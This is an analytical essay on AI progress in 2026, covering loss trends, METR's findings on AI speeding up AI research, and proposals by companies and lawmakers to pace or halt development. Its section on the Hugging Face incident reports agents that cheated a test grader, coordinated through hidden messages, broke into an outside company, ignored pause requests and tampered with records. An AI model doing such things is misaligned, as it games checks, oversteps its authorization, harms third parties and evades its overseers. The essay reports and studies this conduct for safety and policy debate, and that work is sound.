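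El Louadi's two graphs were weaker than his text. One showed models' prediction errors falling steadily, but he calculated those errors from the growth in computing power rather than plotting measured ones. His formula assumes a smooth relationship between the two, so the line would have looked smooth whatever had happened. The other showed research spending rising from $52 billion to $250 billion a year while yearly gains on MMLU, a well-known test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. No model can score above 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit.

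A year later, El Louadi's three findings have held up unevenly. AI now does a substantial part of the work of improving AI, though people still direct that work. In July, agents at OpenAI set out to fool the program that marked their test, organized themselves and broke into another company's systems. Nobody has seen deadly misalignment that people could not correct. El Louadi concluded that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more skeptical of a near-term catastrophe, but by the same reasoning, the events of 2026 should make them somewhat less skeptical.

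### Prediction errors since February 2026

During pretraining, a model repeatedly guesses the next token of a text. If it gives the correct token a probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*. The model's loss is the average of these errors, so better guesses lower it. In the November post, Pachocki reported the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of their training.

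*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to those figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A model that typically gives the correct token a 50 percent chance would give it 51 percent after a year at the old rate and 58 percent after a year at the new rate.

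That is a large change, but it doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to reason and carry out tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve, stresses the same omission. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Measuring progress by loss therefore makes the old rate look slower than it was.

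The data also fit a one-time catch-up by OpenAI. LessWrong user gw (2026) recalls in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs bigger, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may have solved an old problem and then used computing power it already had. If so, the steep line should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. Another year of figures would help distinguish this from a lasting acceleration.

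Others doubt the measurement itself. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. It also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz thinks it probably isn't. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as proof that pretraining was still delivering gains. That is true of 2026. People who said in 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled seem to have been right at the time, but they were wrong to think that AI had stalled too.

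### How much AI helps to build AI

Anthropic gave METR's staff inside access from 12 August to 29 October to judge whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports their findings. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare the recent rate of improvement with an earlier one.

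| Estimate | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR's claim was narrower because it covered only well-specified tasks, the kind on which critics of benchmarks say AI looks best.

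Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version of Anthropic's August report said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public wording was accurate but less informative than "about two" would have been.

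Researchers can also get more work done without speeding up AI progress by the same amount. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR considered Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. If coding used to take up half of a researcher's working time, a standard economic formula puts the researcher's output at 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its earlier level. The company's models would not necessarily improve 2.8 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI doesn't supply more of that. In May, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

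METR's evidence since then points the other way, but the cause is still in dispute. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, before AI could do much research. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI doubled its speed when those models arrived and Anthropic did the same a year later. If reasoning training caused the first jump, it may also have caused the second, and AI's help with coding would then account for much less of it. Anthropic itself attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research. METR had better access than any of these writers, but its 80 percent figure is still a guess.

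OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration* (2026), measures how much its researchers use agents, how much code they change and how many experiments they run, and identifies where the agents' performance remains uneven. Two days later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models' AI research abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic has the same difficulty because its models now score so well on its best research tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them.

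### A year of mathematics

The results in mathematics are the easiest to verify. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9 percent. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, followed in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

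This contradicts Marcus's 2025 judgment that AI could outdo scientists only at menial work. The claim that AI will never do original intellectual work is no longer a valid reason to dismiss the warnings.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof line by line, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward only the correct ones. A success rate of 9 percent is impressive when failed attempts do no harm. Most other work has no such checker, and mistakes in it can do damage.

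### Why faster progress is not evidence of catastrophe

How the events of 2026 bear on the risk of extinction depends on which steps of the argument they affect. A model that proves theorems twice as fast, for example, is not more hostile as a result.

The first step in Carlsmith's six-step calculation is that people become able to build highly capable AI, which he gave a 65 percent chance. If the year's results made that step certain but left the others unchanged, including whether AI seeks power and whether people can stop it, his total would rise only from about 5 percent to about 8 percent.

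Speed matters more if it affects those later steps. Carlsmith gave a 40 percent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive. If researchers had less time to study each model before the next one arrived, and this raised the figure to 60 percent, the total would be about 12 percent. This is the serious argument for worrying about acceleration, and it depends on whether methods for checking models can also speed up. Benchmarks and theorems can't settle that question, and the best evidence so far comes from an accident.

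### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The agents seldom gave up, and some of those stuck on apparently impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the following days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for each other and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would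 help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own chances on the test.

About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face to learn how the test's automatic marker worked. Many already had the correct answers by cheating but expected the marker to check how they had got them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the marker did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized but went ahead.

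The agents obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face and gained control of parts of its systems. They later got administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An internal team had noticed agents leaving messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't see its importance. The company's monitoring caught the July activity on the 19th, eleven days after it began, and OpenAI told the public on the 21st.

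The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also read more than a thousand full transcripts, so their report is much better evidence than a company's word alone.

### From one break-in to the whole internet

Amodei argues that a swarm with the same faults and greater ability could take over the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The White House put the cost of NotPetya, perhaps the most destructive cyberattack so far, at about $10 billion. His forecast can't be judged yet because its deadline falls between March and September 2027. Even if no such attack happens by then, that wouldn't refute him, because he says such a swarm "could be capable" of it. A controlled test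 in which the best agents failed to spread across a realistic network would be better evidence against him.

His extrapolation depends on three things happening together. Agents have to become much more capable in that time, which the year's results make plausible. They have to keep the same faults, although OpenAI has since increased its monitoring and isolated its tests more strictly. And they have to escape to somewhere they can keep running.

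The July attack on Hugging Face faded once many of the agents' test runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that the investigators identified. The agents could use OpenAI's computers only for a limited time. A lasting botnet would need its own computing power, or access that continued after someone switched off the original agents.

The evidence also supports a more limited view of the agents' character than Amodei's description of them as a "fanatically devoted collective". Their willingness to sacrifice their own tasks fits that description, but OpenAI found that they also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues report that when agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions, their stated aim was always to fool the automatic marker, not people. They took little trouble to hide their reasoning, so a person reading it could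 have seen what they were doing, but no one read it in time.

On this view, OpenAI gave capable agents impossible tasks and weak containment, and they cheated on a large scale. Engineers can fix much of that. But the incident wasn't harmless. Without anyone telling them to, the agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones anybody can download, to reach similar ability soon, and some of those developers will take fewer precautions. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", which seems about right, because it did little damage but revealed a fault that could do more.

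### Low risk, for the wrong reason

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models, and the reviews have become less reassuring. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, in part because the models could not do very much. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic's August report then raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

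METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section of that report is the most important of these. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low. It thought so mainly because their capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them trustworthy. It described the company's case as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing non-public examples, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

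Three weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Skeptics can fairly cite these reviews against anyone who says that today's models are about to kill everyone. The reviews also fit Hubinger's position, since he was worried about later models. Models that are safe only because they lack dangerous capabilities are still safe, but their developers should not keep making them more capable without strengthening the safeguards.

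Better alignment tests would help, but current ones are becoming less reliable. In a November study for METR, Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models can increasingly tell which kind they are taking, often because the situation looks fake.

### Why society may change more slowly than the models

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organizations will determine how soon its effects occur. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. Factories took roughly forty years to reorganize around electric motors.

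Kapoor and his co-authors also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. The year's evidence supports them. AI resolved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but according to Naam's figures, agents at AI companies were reliable only on short, everyday research tasks. Kapoor and his co-authors take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that superintelligence will follow.

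Their argument is strongest for harms that depend on adoption. Employers can't replace half of their junior staff with software before they work out how to use it, and an AI system can't mismanage a power grid until someone puts it in charge of one. This gives governments time to react, and is a reason to expect Amodei's forecasts about jobs to prove too early, as his forecast about code did.

The argument that slow adoption limits harm is much weaker for loss of control. Agents broke into Hugging Face even though the company hadn't adopted them. A developer can also use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training, so slow adoption in the wider economy doesn't delay the part of the process that safety researchers fear most. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan partly answer this by calling for more resilience, such as better defenses against cyberattacks, which they consider the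 most neglected protection against AI. But organizations have to put those defenses in place, and if they change as slowly as the three expect, many will still be repairing old software when more capable agents arrive.

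## What the calls for a slowdown ask for, and what the companies have done

Slowing AI development could give organizations time to repair their defenses and researchers time to check new models. People have called for a slowdown since 2023, but their proposals range from a two-week wait inside one company to a worldwide ban. The proposals are easiest to compare by what would stop, for how long, who would enforce it and what would end it.

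### From a six-month pause to a worldwide halt

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs refused. During the pause, the labs should write shared safety rules that outside experts could check. No leading lab stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter about two weeks after registering a new AI company.

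In June 2026 Anthropic published a post warning about recursive self-improvement. The post did not ask anyone to stop, though the press reported it as a call for a pause. Amodei did ask for mandatory testing that month. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he thought more aggressive regulation might be needed later, if AI systems became more of a threat.

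More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in late July. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

Amodei took up the phrase in September and proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as it could be verified.

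On 30 November Amodei turned this into five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
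- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become, and they want companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Their reasoning differs from Amodei's. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they argue people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

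Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, wants a worldwide halt. In their book, he and Yudkowsky suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

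| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | The labs, or governments if they refused | The passing of the period, ideally with safety rules in place |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing, but capability would grow more slowly | No fixed period | Outside evaluators, then agreements backed by governments | No stated condition |
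| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of new models to improve their successors, and any model without adequate safeguards | 60 to 90 days for the wait, no fixed period for other blocks | A government agency and licensed testers | The end of the wait, or better safeguards |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Progress beyond each agreed limit | No fixed period | The companies, by agreement | Proof of adequate safeguards |
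| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence, its precursors and advanced development | A standing ban, plus a pause | The US government, with a new AI department | A change in the law |
| Soares and MIRI | Work toward more capable AI, worldwide | Possibly decades | Governments, under a treaty that tracks chips | Confidence that people can build superintelligence safely |

The companies' November proposals would let AI development continue for now but require adequate safeguards before systems passed certain capability levels. Soares would stop development immediately, until someone shows that continuing is safe. While the evidence is this poor, that difference matters more than the length of any waiting period.

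### What pacing excludes

Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, defends the distinction. He thinks stopping AI and restarting it later, perhaps in a worse position, would be a blunder, whereas pacing means choosing a speed that institutions can handle. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve in practice. Opponents can therefore misrepresent what supporters of pacing want, and supporters can promise benefits that would never arrive.

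Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the danger if a slowdown gave them even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

He is persuasive about laboratory research but less so about everything else. Governments could have used extra time in 2023 to train inspectors, write laws and secure computer systems. Amodei complained in June that legislation "moves very slowly", which is a reason to start early. His argument could also justify postponing a slowdown forever, since researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. He therefore has to say when the danger outweighs what researchers would learn, and he places that point roughly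 at the Hugging Face attack.

### How much time the measures would gain

The 60-to-90-day wait is the most precise of the companies' proposals, so others have been able to estimate its effect. A 60-day wait delays research by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them 20 percent faster, work that takes 60 days with the old model would take 50 with the new one, so the wait sets them back 10 days. If the new model would double their speed, the wait sets them back 30 days. These delays add up over successive models.

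Two teams ran versions of this calculation on a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the delay to two milestones on the way to superintelligence. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence itself.

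| Waiting period | AI does all AI research | AI can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

Neither estimate comes near the year or two that Amodei wants. But both depend on the same model, so they don't confirm each other. The group's earlier forecast of the length of tasks AI could complete was much too high, and Lifland stresses that his figures are highly uncertain.

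Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With Anthropic's other research continuing, Lifland's model estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both assessments could be right, because a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that gives the public almost no extra time.

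### Why one company may not slow down alone

Company leaders say they can't slow down much unless their rivals do. In the example below, two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down or race. The payoffs are invented, and A's is listed first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too, but 4 by racing and taking B's customers. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

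A promise doesn't solve the problem because each company gains by breaking it, but a law can. If the government fined companies 2 points for racing, A would get 2 by racing against a slow rival and lose 1 by racing against a fast one, so slowing down would be better in both cases. This is the best argument for legislation over voluntary pledges, and Amodei accepts it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that no one should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves.

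But the argument is a weaker excuse for racing than it looks, because the table assumes that a company which races alone wins. If A's leaders think that racing might kill everyone, themselves included, they might value racing alone at 2 instead of 4. A would then prefer to slow down whenever B did, since slowing down together is worth 3. If B's leaders felt the same way, neither company would want to cheat, and each would only need to know that the other had slowed down, which embedded evaluators could confirm. The more sincerely executives believe their own warnings, the more a shared slowdown becomes a problem of trust, which evaluators can help to solve.

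Companies can also slow down only a little. One that leads by several months can give up a few weeks and stay ahead. Slowing down may hold back competitors too. Lifland, Halstead and their co-authors point out that Chinese companies train on the output of American models and might steal American methods, so a slower American industry would give them less to copy.

Every company can also argue that it must race because the others would be less careful, but they can't all be the most careful one.

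China makes the problem harder, because no American law can fine a Chinese company. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Amodei wants to protect that lead with export controls and use some of it to work on safety. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, so he considers an international agreement necessary.

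### The dispute over perplexity

If companies agreed to stop at a limit, they would need a way to tell when a model had reached it. Pachocki has proposed using perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the model's loss. A perplexity of 2 means that a model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as someone guessing a coin toss.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants companies to agree on limits and stay below each one until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring what their models do. It also reports, from OpenAI's figures, that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

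Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, the measure many laws use. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released this year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that used more than that. Perplexity measures the result of training, so a company can't avoid a perplexity limit merely by training more efficiently.

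Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but described three drawbacks to using it for a limit. It doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the number by altering the training or the format of the test. And a limit on pretraining would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. His concern is plausible, since the AI in Clark's story learned through reinforcement learning to crash its boat for points.

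Kaplan supported his point about missing gains with scores from Anthropic's own index of capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists them:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. This is a serious objection to a limit based on loss alone. But by Kaplan's own account, Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two men disagree less than it seems. Kaplan would also track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

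The companies can't yet adopt a common limit because each calculates loss on its own private code. A loss of 0.8 at OpenAI isn't equivalent to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic, and outsiders can compare only how fast the two are falling. An independent body could solve this by keeping a secret collection of new text and testing every company's models on it. Neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief, but Kaplan suggests that embedded evaluators could help.

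### What the companies have done since September

Anthropic interrupted some of its work before Amodei's September essay, as Mills and Sabin (2026) reported on 1 September in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its top models that month, "at a real competitive cost". Such a loss would be evidence of sincerity, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for its size.

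Anthropic has kept its promise about evaluators. METR's staff now work in its offices, although the company still has a say in what they publish. Amodei hoped other companies would follow, and to some extent they have. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The title makes the accord sound more ambitious than it is, because President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

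The signatories agreed to independent audits and to protections against AI systems getting into places they shouldn't (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). They are due to have hired outside auditors by 31 December. Standards for internal controls and board reviews should follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Audits might catch a failure like the one at Hugging Face sooner, but these deadlines don't require anyone to slow down. Trump also promised to support the rapid construction of data centers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

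The September appeals had not produced a visible slowdown by the end of November. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's newest model when Coxon resigned, and by late November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra and had a newer model in-house. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. According to the Chinese report, Anthropic's charts also include unreleased models from August, September and November, the last of them far more capable than Fable 5.2. Models also improved faster in 2026 than before.

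On 30 November Amodei announced several changes at Anthropic besides the six-week delay:

- The company will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make future models more capable. Safety teams can use it at once.
- It has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers to detect misuse. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports the pause, which doesn't affect models already on sale.
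- More than 100 technical employees are moving from work on capabilities to work on safety and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Holding back releases costs Anthropic sales but doesn't address the danger that worries Amodei most, AI improving AI inside the company. The 14-day wait does address it, but is much shorter than the one he wants the law to impose. He can fairly reply that one company shouldn't have to do alone what he is asking of everyone. Anthropic calls these steps experiments, so it can drop or extend them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may postpone pretraining again if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

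Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped on the news, and Parekh puts the early rise at about 8 percent, to $98.85. The rise gives some support to the claim that danger sells, which has lacked this kind of share-price evidence. But it is one morning's trading after an announcement that contained a lot of other news. Investors may have liked the prospect of fewer accidents, or of a new law that Anthropic was better prepared for than its rivals. The rise does weaken the argument that the delay was an expensive sacrifice, at least in the short term.

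### Critics who want more and critics who want less

Some critics doubt that the companies want to slow down at all. In *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, in the newsletter Hard Reset, Shultz (2026) cites the companies' contracts with the Pentagon and a report that Anthropic monitors activists who oppose rapid AI development. Like Forlini, he wanted harder evidence from Coxon. He wrote on 10 September, before Amodei's essay, so he couldn't consider the later delays. The military contracts are good evidence that the companies want the government's business, but a company that wanted to slow down could want that too.

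Newport more specifically wants companies to stop developing one narrow kind of agent, which has hacking tools, few restrictions on what it may do, and days to work without supervision. He argues that the danger comes from this kind. He says ordinary coding agents don't behave dangerously, and cites OpenAI's scan of tens of millions of records of their work, which found no high-severity incidents. He thinks companies could give up the dangerous kind with "essentially zero impact" on their expected revenue. If he is right, the prisoner's dilemma hardly applies, because a company would lose little by stopping first.

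Newport's proposal deserves a fuller answer than the companies have given. Amodei tells people who want a halt that stopping would forfeit AI's benefits and let authoritarian states get ahead, but that doesn't explain why a company must run unsupervised agents with hacking tools. A better reply is that developers need to test how well their models can hack before criminals find out, although they could do it with much stronger containment. Another is that customers increasingly pay for agents that work by themselves for hours or days, so Newport has probably underestimated how much companies would lose by giving up long unsupervised tasks in general.

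The people most worried about extinction consider pacing too weak. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing the lead. He supports most of Amodei's principles, but expects officials to argue endlessly over which models are safe enough, because the science of measuring risk is so poor. He would rather limit the computing power companies can use for AI research, because computing power is easier to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying in the lead so that others will copy its safety practices. He argues that the strategy also encourages others to copy Anthropic's speed, and he considers its safety practices "woefully inadequate".

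Amodei replies to both that careful work can make the risk very small and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The disagreement is therefore about how hard alignment is. Pacing is enough if another year of good engineering would solve alignment, but it only postpones the disaster slightly if the work would take decades.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay, calls OpenAI's proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because a limit that rises only after proof of safety is still a limit. But OpenAI hasn't said what the first limit is or what would count as proof.

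Others think even these requests go too far. Altman, Musk and Hassabis welcomed Amodei's September essay within hours, but Parekh writes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented and that Washington then called the idea a hoax. Huang sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, and Karpf alleges that Amodei might profit from rules that suit Anthropic. Neither man's financial interest shows whether a slowdown is a good idea.

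### Whether the alarm is larger than the request

The companies ask for much less than their most alarming statements would justify. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of the future, yet in the same essay they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet to align a superintelligence, and a 14-day wait is a very small response to that problem.

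Amodei also asks for less delay than his own reasoning calls for. He wants an extra year or two, but the only delay he gives a length for would gain about four months if the forecasting model is right. His rule about capability thresholds could make up the difference, though the size of his request is unknown until someone sets those thresholds. If a government enforced the rule strictly, it would stop development for as long as safeguards failed to improve, unless the thresholds were set too high to have any effect.

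An executive who asks for too little may still be sincerely afraid. He might think the world needs ten years but ask for one because he thinks Congress would grant it. Amodei's requests have also grown, from publishing safety procedures to mandatory testing in June and government power over training in November. Someone who used warnings only for publicity would have little reason to keep asking for stronger government powers over his own company.

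The companies could narrow the gap without waiting for Congress by saying in advance what would make them stop. Amodei has promised to stop if he is persuaded that nobody can build AI safely, but he has not said what evidence would persuade him. Anthropic had a more definite commitment of this kind until February, when it decided that stopping would not help if other companies continued.
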